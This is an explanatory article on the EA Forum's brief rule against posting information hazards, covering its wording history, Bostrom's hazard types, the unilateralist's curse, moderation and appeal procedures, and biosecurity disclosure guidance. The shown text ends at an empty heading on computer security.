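# The EA Forum's rule on posting hazardous biological and AI information

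## What does the EA Forum's rule say, and where did it come from?

The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) is a public website for long-form discussion among followers of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways of doing good. It opened in 2014, according to the site's encyclopedia entry on itself, *Effective Altruism Forum*. Ryan Carey set it up, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit that supports the movement, took over running it in 2017. Its moderators publish a list of things they may delete, and one item is, in full, "Information hazards that concern us".

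The EA Forum's rule on information hazards is five words long. An information hazard is a risk of harm that arises from the spread of true information, such as working instructions for a weapon. The rule mentions neither biology nor AI, although Forum users mostly raise concerns about information hazards in those two fields.

The problem is almost bound to come up because many of the movement's members work on preventing engineered pandemics or on the dangers of advanced AI, and it is hard to write usefully about stopping a catastrophe without saying something about how it could happen. The Forum's topic page on information hazards collects posts on gene drives (genetic changes built to spread through a wild population), mirror bacteria (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules) and AI models that anyone can download.

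The Forum's design also makes hazardous information easy to post and hard to remove. When the Centre for Effective Altruism announced a rebuilt Forum in July 2018, it hoped researchers would post their unpublished rough notes there, and it promised to keep posts "easily searchable using Google". Nobody needs permission to post, and moderators check only a newcomer's first contribution. Since December 2022, every new post has carried a licence that lets anyone copy and republish it. Deleting a post therefore removes only the Forum's copy, usually after some people have already read it.

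### What counts as an information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper, *Information Hazards*. *What are information hazards?* (2020), a short explainer from Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risk, quotes his definition: a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes falsehoods, which also do damage but raise a different problem, and the Forum deals with them in a separate item on its list. Because the definition requires only a risk of harm, a paper on a dangerous-looking technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe.

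Bostrom divides information hazards into many types. A *data hazard* comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without details. His example is using a fission reaction to make a bomb, because a capable team that has the idea can work out the rest. Merely showing that something can be done can also be hazardous, because imitators then know their effort won't be wasted.

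A moderator can remove a data hazard from a post and keep the argument. With an idea hazard, the argument itself may be dangerous, and the moderator would then have to remove the whole post.

Repeating public information can also be dangerous, because it can create an *attention hazard*. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through a huge number of possible methods, most of them ineffective. A well-informed writer who points to the most potent ones has done part of that search, even if every fact in the piece was already in a library. Bostrom notes that defenders can do this by accident. If they talk constantly about one class of weapon, an adversary may conclude that it is the promising one. This could easily happen on a forum full of careful people ranking threats by severity.

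The definition is also very wide. Bostrom's list includes *spoiler hazards*, so the ending of a detective novel counts. Convergence Analysis says some people wrongly limit the term to truths that hurt only the person who learns them. It also advises against applying the label to all biological research merely because some of it might prove harmful, and suggests "potential information hazard" for cases where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm. A rule against all information hazards would be unworkable, so the Forum's rule relies almost entirely on the words "that concern us" to limit what it covers.

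The concept also doesn't settle what people should do about a hazard once they have found one. According to the EA Forum's topic page *Information hazard*, how far people should suppress dangerous knowledge depends on their moral views (such as whether knowledge is good in itself) and on what they expect suppression to achieve. In his conclusion, Bostrom allows that the best policy may be a firm commitment to very wide freedom of inquiry, but he insists that such a policy has costs. He adds that the strongest reason for it may itself be an information hazard, because convenient exceptions could weaken fragile norms of truthfulness.

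### The unilateralist's curse

Even sensible authors need a rule, because each decides separately what to post. Bostrom, with Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When many people can each release something alone, the one who most underestimates the harm decides for all of them.

Suppose 25 people independently come across the same dangerous finding, which none of them ought to publish. Each is careful, and has only a 4% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that any given person holds back is 0.96, and the chance that all 25 do is 0.96 multiplied by itself 25 times, about 0.36. So the chance that at least one of them publishes is

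$$1 - 0.96^{25} \approx 0.64.$$

If 25 people are each right 96% of the time, the finding leaks about two times in three. With 50 people, it leaks 87% of the time. This happens even though nobody is reckless or ill-meaning, because one person is enough to leak the finding, however many others stay silent.

The calculation assumes that people's mistakes are independent, which is too pessimistic for a community whose members read the same things. If all 25 made the same mistakes, they would all make the same decision about publishing, and the risk would fall back to 4%. For real groups, the risk is somewhere between that and the calculated figure.

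The arithmetic also shows why people are so often advised to ask someone first. Suppose each of the 25 consults one other person with the same 4% error rate and publishes only if both judge the finding safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that both people in a pair are wrong is 0.0016, and the chance of a leak across the whole group drops from 64% to about 4%. The drop is much smaller if the second person shares the author's assumptions. The drawback is that some harmless and useful posts won't get both approvals.

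*Bioinfohazards* (Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, 2019), a post on the Forum, applies the curse to biosecurity with an invented case. One researcher reports that a country's water supply is vulnerable to a made-up biological agent, and is careful about methods. A second researcher then publishes possible implementations, including sequence information and laboratory procedures. Both want to prevent harm. The post also suggests that people whose job is to look for threats will spend more time among risky ideas than other scientists do, which would make the field unusually exposed.

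### The text of the rule

The rule is in the *Guide to norms on the Forum*, which sets out what moderators encourage, discourage and remove. Lizka Vaintrob, then a content specialist at the Centre for Effective Altruism, first posted the guide on 28 April 2022, and other staff have edited it since. The part of the guide that moderators say they enforce includes a list headed "What we discourage (and may delete or edit out)". Information hazards are third on that list, after rudeness and material advocating major harm, and before deliberate misinformation, spam, trolling and clickbait titles.

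The second and third items on the list look similar but cover different things. The item on advocating harm covers what a text urges its readers to do, so it doesn't prohibit a biosecurity researcher from describing a weakness in order to get it fixed. The item on information hazards could prohibit that, because it applies whatever the author intended. It is the only item on the list that a kind, honest and well-argued essay could break.

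The rule also gives moderators wide discretion. They "may" delete material, and the hazard has to be one that concerns "us". The test is therefore whether the moderators are concerned, so an author can't check a draft against it in advance. The rule doesn't cover how moderators use this discretion or how an author can appeal.

### How the wording changed

The Forum did not start with this rule. In May 2018, the EA Forum's FAQ listed spam, abuse and material advocating major harm or illegal activities as content that moderators deleted, but it had no entry on dangerous information. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Additional plans for the new EA Forum* (2018), dated 7 September, included the text planned for the rebuilt site's user guide, and the guide's list of deletable material had no such entry either.

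The line does appear in the guide that grew out of that plan, *How to use the Forum* (Wise and Gertler, 2018). Julia Wise first posted the guide on 5 September 2018, but the moderators kept revising it under the same date, and the surviving final version lists the team as of February 2022. The text planned for the guide in September 2018 lacked the line, so someone almost certainly added it later. In April 2022, a new set of pages, including the norms guide, replaced the old guide and kept the line word for word.

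| Version | Entry on advocating harm | Entry on information hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Old Forum's FAQ, May 2018 | "materials advocating major harm or illegal activities" | none |
| Planned user guide, September 2018 | same | none |
| Final version of the user guide, February 2022 | same | "Information hazards that concern us" |
| Norms guide, July 2023 | same, plus "materials that may be easily perceived as such" | same |
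| Norms guide, May 2026 | as in 2023 | same |

The line could therefore have first appeared at any time in a period of about three and a half years. The open beta of the new Forum began on 18 October 2018, and nothing from that autumn suggests that the moderators were thinking about hazards. Gertler (2018), in *What's Changing With the New Forum?*, wrote that moderation on the old site had mostly meant removing spam and offensive posts, and that the team expected to use powers such as deletion "very rarely". Discussion of information hazards (infohazards) increased on the Forum in 2019 and 2020, when *Bioinfohazards*, the Convergence Analysis explainer and several other posts came out. The moderators may well have added the line in those years, but the timing of other people's posts is weak evidence, and any date up to February 2022 remains possible.

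In the EA Forum's July 2023 version of the guide, the neighbouring entry had expanded to cover material that readers might mistake for advocacy of harm, and the heading had gained the words "or edit out". The change to the heading matters more for hazards, because it means moderators may remove a passage and leave the rest of a post up. The wording of the hazard line stayed the same.

One later copy of the guide, from July 2026, lacks the line. It also lacks the entries on rudeness, spam and harassment, which the Forum surely still prohibits, so the omission looks like a copying error.

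### What the rule leaves out

The guide doesn't define an information hazard or specify how serious or likely a harm must be before it "concerns" anyone. It is unclear whether the phrase ever linked to a longer explanation. Other items on the same list have footnotes, including one that explains at some length what does and doesn't count as harassment and another that covers deadnaming.

As of July 2026, Lizka's guide mentions AI only as a tool for writing posts. It requires a notice at the top of any post that is more than 10% AI-generated text.

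The Forum also has a separate, fuller policy on personal information. Under *An update to our policies on revealing personal information on the Forum* (Lizka, 2023), whether someone may post such information depends on how sensitive it is, how relevant it is to the community and how public it already is. A very similar test would work for dangerous information. A moderator could ask how much harm the information might do, how much the discussion needs it, and how easily a malicious reader could find it elsewhere, though drawing attention to information that is already public can still do harm (an attention hazard).

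A precise rule might have to name the topics that worry the moderators, and a list of those would itself be an attention hazard. This is a decent argument against publishing examples, but not against publishing criteria. Saying little also has a drawback that the moderators recognise in other contexts. Addison and Lizka (2025), in *Some moderation team principles*, published part of the team's internal handbook, which warns that users will avoid useful behaviour if they fear bans for something "they can't quite understand". The published part doesn't cover information hazards. One user, Montazeri (2023), in *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, asked for a manual with clearer guidance and a hotline that newcomers could text with the question "Is this an infohazard?"

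Finally, the rule does not require anyone to consult others before posting. Guidance by the biosecurity practitioners Chris Bakerlee and Tessa Alexanian recommends doing so when discussing biological risks, but it is not a Forum rule. The Forum's own advice leans toward posting. *You should write on the EA Forum*, an official companion page from April 2022, includes "infohazards" among the things not to post, again without a definition, but tells anyone in doubt about a post to "message us (or just post it)". This is good advice for the nervous newcomers the page addresses, whose worst likely outcome is a post that nobody reads, but it is wrong for the one author in 25 who has misjudged a dangerous finding and who probably won't be in doubt anyway.

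## What do moderators do when a post may be hazardous?

The Forum has no separate procedure for information hazards. Moderators follow the same steps for a post that might help someone build a weapon as they do for a rude comment or an advert. Lizka's norms guide covers those steps in a few short paragraphs.

### From first check to appeal

A newcomer's first post generally stays off the Frontpage, the site's main list of posts, until an administrator has checked that it isn't spam and doesn't break the norms. According to *Postmortem on mod action on the April fools post* (2023), a moderator's account of a mistake, the team was then approving almost all new users, except in extreme cases such as spam or calls to violence. A check this loose would probably catch an obvious weapon recipe, but it could easily miss a technical detail that only a specialist would recognise.

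After that, the moderators depend on readers, because they don't read everything on the site. Anyone can open the menu beside a post, choose "Report" and write a note to the moderators. The guide encourages people to do this even if they aren't sure a post breaks a rule. Reporting a hazard privately is much better than commenting under the post, because a comment could show every later reader where the dangerous part is.

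The moderators can then delete the post, edit out a passage or leave the post as it is. They can remove a post by moving it back to the author's drafts, and can restore it from there. Readers see no special message. An administrator of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI whose software the EA Forum uses, describes the same step in *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies*.

The moderators promise to tell authors when they remove something. They are open to discussing how it broke the rules and whether a revised version would be acceptable, which helps when a useful post contains one dangerous detail. In more serious cases they may suspend the author. A ban applies to the person, so opening a second account breaks it.

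Anyone can appeal through an online form, for themselves or someone else, and can do so anonymously. The moderators have said they are working on a process in which someone outside their team would review every appeal. The version of the guide that lists the moderators as of August 2025 still describes this process as in development.

That version lists five moderators and six advisers but doesn't provide for consulting a biologist or an AI specialist about a suspected hazard. It says the moderators "try to be pretty light on moderation" and don't remove everything that somebody claims breaks the rules, though they reserve the right to do what they think is correct.

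The 2023 postmortem gives a timeline of the removal of an offensive post about sexual assault. The post was apparently meant as satire and had nothing to do with information hazards. It went up at 10:49 am on a Sunday. A moderator noticed the first report at 1:03 pm and started a discussion with colleagues, one of whom proposed a ban at 4:56 pm. The team removed the post at 10:18 pm, after noticing about six more reports. By then it had been up for eleven and a half hours and about 190 people had viewed it.

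The moderators thought this response time was acceptable for a Sunday, and it probably was for an offensive post. Readers had voted the post down to −185 karma (the site's score for posts and users), so few people browsing the Forum would have come across it. Karma would help much less with a hazardous post, which can be well written and popular. A low score also doesn't stop people from linking to a post. At least 84% of this one's views came from Twitter, although the moderators think many of those visitors arrived after the removal.

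One commenter suggested a way to hide a post temporarily while moderators decide what to do, and a moderator replied that moving it to drafts already does roughly that. It makes sense to hide a suspected hazard before discussing it, because moderators can't recall copies that readers make while the post is up. If the post turns out to be harmless, the author has lost a day or so.

### Conflicts of interest

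Because the effective altruism community is small, moderators often know the people whose posts they judge. The team adopted a written conflict of interest policy on 25 July 2025, and Cheng (2025) made it public that October in *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy*. Under the policy, moderators should tell their colleagues about any conflict. The larger the conflict, the stronger the case for someone else to lead, but the conflicted moderator may still give an opinion. If the case involves a moderator's partner or employer, the moderator should avoid even appearing to press for a result.

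The Centre for Effective Altruism pays for the moderation and employs some of the moderators, so when a case concerns the Centre, those employees should prefer to let an outside moderator run it. The team should also generally lean against moderating criticism of the Centre. Sarah Cheng, the head moderator and a Centre employee, plans to defer to others in such cases but acknowledges that she can always veto a decision.

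By default, the moderators don't announce that someone has stepped aside, though they will make exceptions. An author whose post they remove may therefore never learn who took part in the decision. The policy covers only moderators, so if they asked a biosecurity expert about a post, it wouldn't require the expert to disclose a connection to the author, who could easily be a colleague or rival.

The moderation team explained on the EA Forum that in two earlier cases of vote manipulation, the moderators who made the decisions saw only anonymised data. A post would be harder to anonymise, since specialists can often recognise each other's work.

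### What the public record shows

There appears to be no publicly documented case of the moderators removing a post as an information hazard.

The EA Forum's *Moderator Comments* page collects moderators' official remarks. None of its ten latest entries, as stored in October 2026, concerns an information hazard. They include six-month bans for sockpuppeting (using extra accounts to fake support) and for trolling, a three-month ban for rudeness, and a ban on somebody who had returned under a new account. The others are a warning about civility, a locked thread, some reminders to keep discussions polite and a note about a charity's donation-matching offer. An older thread of moderation updates is mostly about double voting and ban evasion. It also lists one post removed for being off topic, in which the author estimated the chances of finding a suitable partner and linked to a dating profile.

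This silence is only weak evidence that no removals have happened, because moderators would have good reason to keep a removal quiet. Announcing it would tell people that something dangerous was on the site, and somebody may have kept a copy. Bradshaw (2020), in *Exploring the Streisand Effect*, explains that trying to suppress information can spread it more widely, partly because suppression is a good sign that the information is worth having. The effect is named after Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to restrict online views of her home led far more people to look at it.

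The procedure doesn't require an announcement. The moderators promise to alert the author, and they handle many less serious matters by private message to spare people embarrassment. Some hazardous posts also never reach the site. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* describes people in the field as often wary of sharing information online at all.

Moderators have probably removed few posts for information hazards, though the number could easily be more than zero. Authors are free to complain when their posts are removed, and Forum users readily complain about moderation at length. If such removals were common, somebody would probably have objected publicly by now.

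Secrecy also makes the moderators hard to hold to account. Jansen and Martin's *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* examines five tactics that censors use to reduce outrage, the first of which is hiding the censorship. Outsiders couldn't tell a moderator who silently removed a post to protect the public from one who did it to protect a friend.

### The dstudiocode appeal

The best-documented dispute over a removed post arose under the neighbouring rule on material advocating major harm, not the rule on information hazards. It still shows how the moderators apply a loosely worded rule when somebody challenges them.

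A user called dstudiocode submitted a post that ended by asking whether murdering a meat-eater could be "ethical". The moderators rejected the post and, probably in August 2024, announced a one-month ban from the EA Forum for content that "could be interpreted as promoting violence or illegal activities". This test was looser than the one in the norms guide, which covers material that readers may "easily" perceive as advocating harm. Several users objected, and Neel Nanda and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, appealed. The moderator who wrote the notice apologised for it, explaining that they had rushed it and used template language.

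Two other moderators and a moderation adviser, none of whom had taken part in the original decision, reviewed the case. They explained their decision in unusual detail on the EA Forum. All three thought the Forum should have some rule of this kind, but they split two to one on whether the post had broken it. The dissenter thought the post was acceptable because it wasn't a call to action. The other two thought it broke the rule even though it was framed as a philosophical question, but they disagreed about whether the right response was a temporary ban or only a warning.

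The user's record also counted. After 8 posts and 30 comments, dstudiocode's total karma was −38. The user had repeatedly submitted similar material, including from a second account, and had apparently lied about that account when asked. The panel replaced the ban with a warning and, for the three weeks left of the ban, a rate limit of one comment every three days and one post a week.

The panel also considered quoting the whole post so that users could see what it was ruling on. It decided against this, again with the same person dissenting, because moderators should probably avoid republishing material objectionable enough to take down. The public therefore had to debate a post it couldn't read. One critic partly withdrew a strongly worded comment after learning this, since the judgement depended on how bad the post was.

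Three people with plenty of time and the full text couldn't agree on whether a short post advocated harm. Moderators would probably find it at least as hard to agree on whether a piece of virology "concerns" them, and they would also need technical knowledge.

The panel admitted that it couldn't put this much effort into most appeals. It made the effort in this case partly because established users made arguments that it thought deserved a serious answer. An author accused of posting an information hazard might not have that support, because other users can't easily defend a post they haven't seen.

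### Does vague wording chill discussion?

Ngo welcomed the rate limit but objected to the rule. He thought the clause about material that people may easily perceive as advocating harm has a "chilling effect". He asked whether he could be banned for quoting the philosopher Peter Singer on the moral status of newborn babies, or for asking what would follow if Singer were right. He argued that moderators who worry about how outsiders will react put the discussion at the mercy of "whoever is most hostile to you, or whoever is craziest". He also thought that effective altruism grew out of uncomfortable conversations, and that nobody can know in advance which ones will matter.

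One user replied that moderators have to draw a line somewhere, and that a flat ban on hypotheticals about murdering recognisable groups of people would be fairer than asking them to weigh each case. Authors would lose little under such a ban, because they can usually make the same philosophical point with a non-violent example. Somebody then asked whether it would rule out discussing the death penalty, which suggests that the ban's scope wouldn't be entirely clear.

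Another user thought the Forum was the wrong place for these conversations because it is public, its readers have very different expectations, and a hostile article about one post could make unrelated projects lose funding. Ngo answered that the Forum is the best place for the community to discover its mistakes, and that censorship drives away the people who care most about the truth.

The most useful reply on information hazards distinguished between removing a post and punishing its author. The reply's writer could accept a broad rule for removals, but thought a suspension requires either clear notice of how the moderators interpret the rule or a post that any reasonable person would see as a problem. This seems right. When a rule is this vague, someone whose post is removed for the first time over an honest misjudgement shouldn't also be banned.

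Ngo's complaint about the refusal to quote the post is weaker when a post contains hazardous information, because a quoted laboratory protocol works just as well as the original. He relied on the difference between using words and mentioning them, which does apply to a call to violence, since quoting one doesn't amount to making one.

His worry about chilling discussion, however, applies more strongly to hazardous posts, because the moderators may be unable to explain their decisions. Crawford and colleagues complain that calling something an "Info hazard!" ends a discussion by fiat, since the reasons might be hazardous too. They warn that the conversation may then move to places with no moderation.

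### A rule with the details filled in

The Forum's policy on personal information shows that its moderators can write a detailed rule when they want to. Lizka explains that the policy is meant to make decisions more objective and to keep the potential for censorship low. It includes worked examples:

| Example | Moderators' response |
|---|---|
| Someone's home address | Remove it immediately and probably ban the poster |
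| A Forum employee who promotes cigarettes turns out to have had ties to a cigarette company | Users should be able to post this |
| Two users are dating, judging by their comments | Probably remove it if it is sensitive or not very relevant, but perhaps keep or encode it if there may be a conflict of interest |

The encoding is rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet. It hides a name from search engines, but anyone reading the page can decode it. Moderators may also ask an author to delay a post, or hide something immediately and restore it if they change their minds. They promise that whenever they edit or remove personal information, they will either explain the change in a public comment or contact the poster.

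Users could argue with this policy because it was specific. One objected that it discouraged unverified rumours, arguing that the community had suffered more from harm people were afraid to mention than from false accusations. Another was pleased that users could now check whether the moderators were enforcing the rule without bias.

The requests for delay and the option to hide a post first and restore it later would also suit information hazards. Rot13 wouldn't be much use against someone looking for dangerous material, and one commenter expected AI to enable search engines to read it anyway. The worked examples would need more care. The policy can safely use a home address as an example without printing a real one. For biology, the moderators could similarly name a type of information, such as step-by-step laboratory instructions, without linking it to a particular pathogen.

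## How can an author judge a biology post, and whom should they ask?

A list of that kind already exists for biology, though it wasn't written for the Forum. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, by Bakerlee and Alexanian, sorts topics into those that people can generally discuss and those they should leave alone. The May 2024 version is for people taking or leading a pandemics course at BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. Bakerlee and Alexanian stress that the guidance isn't official policy, and they expect to keep changing it.

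They write about global catastrophic biological risk, the risk of a natural or deliberate biological event that does severe harm worldwide. They use "info hazard" only for true information that makes such an event more likely if the wrong people get it. This is much narrower than Bostrom's definition. It would exclude information on how to poison one household, though the Forum's moderators would surely still want that removed.

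They make six recommendations:

1. Don't brainstorm new ways to do harm with biology.
2. Where possible, discuss threats through well-known historical examples.
3. Concentrate on defences that work against many threats and have few downsides.
4. Consult other people before acting to reduce catastrophic biological risks.
5. Step in kindly when a discussion drifts towards hazards.
6. Use the available resources, including people who have offered to help.

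The third makes many posts easier to write, since an author can argue for cleaner indoor air or better protective equipment without describing any particular pathogen. The fourth applies directly to Forum authors, because Bakerlee and Alexanian give publishing a blog post as an example of an action that calls for advice. Their reason is the unilateralist's curse. The fifth is harder to follow on a public website, because a comment thread stays on the page, whereas somebody in a seminar can change the subject without explaining why. A private message is usually better.

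The line between safe and unsafe topics often runs through the middle of a subject:

| Generally safe to discuss | Possible information hazard |
|---|---|
| A hypothetical virus, described only by how deadly and contagious it is | Speculation about the biology behind it |
| The fact that some companies selling synthetic DNA don't screen orders adequately | A list of those companies |
| How well language models explain known biological weapons agents | What models can do to generate ideas for new ones |

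The information in the right-hand column would save an attacker some work. Bakerlee and Alexanian think it is generally safe to discuss things that are already well known, which is a stricter test than whether they are public. A paper that anyone can download but few people have read may still be an attention hazard.

The row on language models is probably the most outdated. In March 2024, Bakerlee and Alexanian thought the published tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse biology seemed fairly responsible, partly because the testers looked at known methods instead of searching for new ones. Models are far more capable now, so authors shouldn't rely too heavily on that judgement.

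According to the guidance, most life sciences research could help someone do harm to some degree, and working scientists have no reason to panic about a project that is about as risky as the median thesis.

### What early disclosure costs

Keeping quiet about hazardous information can reduce risk even if somebody else will eventually publish it. Bakerlee and Alexanian illustrate this with an invented example in which a new weapon design accounts for 5% of all catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. If nobody discloses the design now, others will rediscover it and discuss it widely in exactly 10 years, which leaves 20 years of exposure. If it becomes common knowledge today, the world is exposed for 30 years, 50% longer.

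They conclude that disclosure could add 2.5 percentage points to the total 30-year risk. This is a slip. If the total risk is $R$, the design's share of it is $0.05R$, and disclosure adds

$$0.05R \times \frac{30}{20} - 0.05R = 0.025R.$$

Disclosure adds 2.5% of the total risk, so a total of 10% would rise by 0.25 percentage points, to 10.25%. The published figure would be right only if the design itself had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, which isn't how the example is set up.

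The correction cuts the risk to a tenth in this case, but 0.25 percentage points is still a 1-in-400 chance of a worldwide catastrophe, which is far too high for a blog post to justify. Very few posts will contain anything this dangerous, and most wouldn't make it common knowledge.

The result also depends on strong assumptions, and Bakerlee and Alexanian themselves call the example contrived. One assumption is that every year of exposure is equally risky. If the necessary technology is getting cheaper, the early years should be safer than the later ones. If the annual risk rises in a straight line from zero today, the first 10 years carry an eighth as much risk as the following 20, and disclosure adds about 0.6% of the total.

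Assuming that rediscovery is certain, however, can understate the harm of disclosure. In the original example, each year of exposure adds 0.25% of the total risk. Suppose there is only an even chance that somebody rediscovers the design in 10 years, and that otherwise nobody does within the 30. Without disclosure, the expected exposure is 10 years, so disclosure adds 20 years and 5% of the original total risk, twice as much as before. Long delays do happen. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that Darwin arrived at natural selection about 20 years before Wallace, although the idea looked obvious to at least one contemporary once he heard it.

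The example also leaves out defence, which probably matters most. If defenders need 15 years to make a design harmless once it is public, it is dangerous for 15 years whether it comes out now or in 10 years, so early disclosure adds no exposure. Bakerlee and Alexanian doubt that defenders would usually manage this, because biological weaknesses are much harder to patch than software and the best response to a specific threat may be the broad defences people were planning anyway. They accept that it is sometimes right to tell a few people who could develop countermeasures.

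### How dangerous is a particular detail?

Few authors could quantify the risk of their own drafts, but they can ask how much a detail would help someone cause harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) suggests comparing the detail with what is already widely available. Highly hazardous information gives people a significant new capacity to do harm.

Many dangerous projects require several pieces of information. A piece is less hazardous when many of the others are still missing, and the pieces that are hardest to find are the most hazardous. The hardest to find may be practical know-how that scientists seldom write down, so an offhand tip about getting a technique to work could matter more than an alarming experimental result. Information is also more dangerous if it makes up for something else an attacker lacks, such as money or equipment.

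The risk also depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are few and sophisticated, they probably know the easy ideas already, so publishing one mainly helps defenders. But most members of a large, unskilled group might not have thought of even an easy idea alone. Crawford and colleagues also consider careless people, whom an author thinking only about terrorists would miss. In 1997 a rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand after the authorities had refused to approve it for pest control. Officials believe that farmers smuggled it in and released it.

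Hazards also change with time. When researchers put the smallpox genome online, nobody could build an organism from its genetic sequence. DNA synthesis has since become much cheaper, and nobody can withdraw the published genome. An author should therefore think about what readers will be able to do with a post in ten years.

Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. But caution backfired in their best case study. In 2013, scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed. This limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment and made a mistaken alarm harder to correct. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, their results contradicted the earlier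 findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins.

The worst outcome in that case was probably a new terror weapon rather than a global catastrophe, so Lewis and colleagues think the balance may have favoured at least limited disclosure. They set a higher bar for disclosing a 2001 experiment in which a modified mouse virus killed vaccinated mice, because the same approach applied to smallpox might have threatened civilisation.

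Crawford and colleagues devote a section to the risks of secrecy. Good ideas for defence may never reach the people who could use them, and talented newcomers may conclude that nobody is working on the problem. Dangerous work may also continue because no outsider hears about it. In the early 1970s, a graduate student told others that her laboratory might use a virus to carry bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. One listener warned her supervisor, Paul Berg, that the virus could cause tumours in small animals. According to Crawford and colleagues, the laboratory hadn't fully thought through the danger until then.

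These examples don't all support the same default, but they suggest treating whether to tell anyone and whom to tell as separate questions. Lewis and colleagues recommend the form of disclosure that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. For a Forum author, that will often be a private document sent to a few people.

### Whom to ask

In *If you’re not an expert in a field that has inforisks*, a Forum user called more better asked where to take a question that might itself be hazardous, since a search engine, a chatbot and a public post all seemed unwise. Bakerlee, who worked on biosecurity at the funder Open Philanthropy, offered to help with general questions and specific concerns. People could reach him through a short online form, anonymously if they preferred. He asked them to leave out potentially sensitive details, and said he could arrange a more secure channel, such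 as a phone call, if those details proved necessary.

He made the same offer in another thread, *How to disclose a new x risk*, and again with Alexanian in the 2024 guidance. In a first message, an author can therefore just give the draft's general subject and say that one part may be sensitive, without identifying the weakness or method.

Another commenter suggested asking very vague questions in public and making them gradually more specific until an expert called for caution. This is a bad plan because the warning would come only after the author had posted the dangerous question, and it would show everyone where to look. If no warning came, the experts might just not have read the question.

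The person who asked the question in *How to disclose a new x risk* doubted that a prominent scientist would reply to a stranger. Gregory Lewis, lead author of the 2018 paper, answered that he would far rather have someone "pester" him with a mistaken worry than see a serious one spread because its discoverer was too nervous to write. He also advised leaving out the details at first. Another user thought experts too busy to talk would at least know which junior colleague to suggest.

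Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, so the advice in these threads to talk to somebody at "Open Phil" now means Coefficient Giving. Bakerlee still works there, as an associate program officer for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, according to Coefficient Giving's staff profile, *Chris Bakerlee*. Alexanian, who offered to answer general questions by email, now leads technical work on a free tool for screening DNA orders at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, according to *Tessa Alexanian*, a profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme.

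However, Bakerlee's offer is at least two and a half years old. An author who gets no reply should ask someone else rather than treat silence as permission. Asking a funder can also be awkward, because the person who hears about a near-mistake may later help decide on the author's grant. The anonymous form helps with this, and according to the guidance, Alexanian doesn't make grants in the field.

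Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who moved into biosecurity, agreed that talking to an experienced person was much better than writing up a concern, but said this approach "doesn't scale very well". He didn't think the poor scaling was a problem yet.

The advice an author gets may also depend heavily on whom they ask. *Anonymous answers*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, collects the views of eleven biosecurity experts on managing information hazards. At least four wanted more openness. One of them thought that realistic accounts of how hard it is to build a weapon would discourage attackers, while exciting stories about garage-built plagues would inspire them. Another expert would disclose information publicly only when absolutely necessary, and worried that merely acknowledging a possible harm could be dangerous. Those two would probably give different advice on the same draft,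 so it makes sense to ask more than one person about a hard case.

### The case against heavy caution

Nadia Montazeri, whose biosecurity research Open Philanthropy funded, argued in *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* that caution had made newcomers too deferential. Senior people disagreed about what counted as a hazard and couldn't always explain their reasons safely, so their juniors copied the conclusions without learning the reasoning. One researcher told her that newcomers fixated on a "gospel" of approved projects, mainly protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Montazeri added that Open Philanthropy was effectively the gatekeeper for all the movement's efforts to build a biosecurity community, and that its staff were unusually cautious and had too little time to explain their thinking.

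Her worked example is a stockpile of powered respirators for 1% of the world's population. At $500 each, they would cost $40 billion, and because they last about five years, maintaining the stockpile would cost roughly $8 billion a year, not including storage. Anyone who proposes this needs to explain which threats would defeat cheaper equipment, and people are afraid to discuss that kind of thing.

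One commenter replied that advocates should use the least hazardous justification available. Natural pandemics are reason enough to stockpile basic protective equipment, and laboratory accidents probably justify developing advanced equipment. This is sensible advice for talking to most governments, but it doesn't help a researcher decide whether respirators are the best use of $40 billion. It could also worsen another problem Montazeri raised, since outsiders may distrust advocates who hold back their real reasons.

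Bakerlee and Alexanian answer the point about priorities more directly, saying they have managed to think through a fair number of the arguments themselves, mostly using historical weapons programmes and gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily). They would bet that a decision rarely depends on the mechanics of a speculative threat. One of the anonymous experts who spoke to 80,000 Hours strongly disagreed. This expert found it very hard to prioritise without a detailed model of the problem, and said that a small number of people had used concerns about hazards to gain a great deal of power. The expert added that, when it was possible to check those people's reasoning, they made too many errors to deserve that much trust.

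The expert's complaint is hard to dismiss because secrecy also hides the evidence that would show whether it is right. Montazeri's claim of a "backlash" against the movement's biosecurity work is weaker. When a reader later asked for examples, Alexanian gave several published criticisms but described them as suspicion or criticism. The reader doubted that a refusal to discuss threats had caused them.

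Hazards don't explain all of the silence, either. Replying to a post by Crawford and colleagues, Lewis said that people were often discreet mainly because biosecurity is a mature field with powerful interests and delicate politics, where a clumsy post can alienate people whose support a good idea needs. One of the post's authors answered that people had repeatedly shut down discussions of disease in the movement's spaces, and that many of them seemed to understand the concept of an infohazard better than biology. Both can be true, so an author who asks for advice should find out whether the adviser is worried about danger or diplomacy, because only danger makes a post an information hazard.

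### Why not copy computer security?

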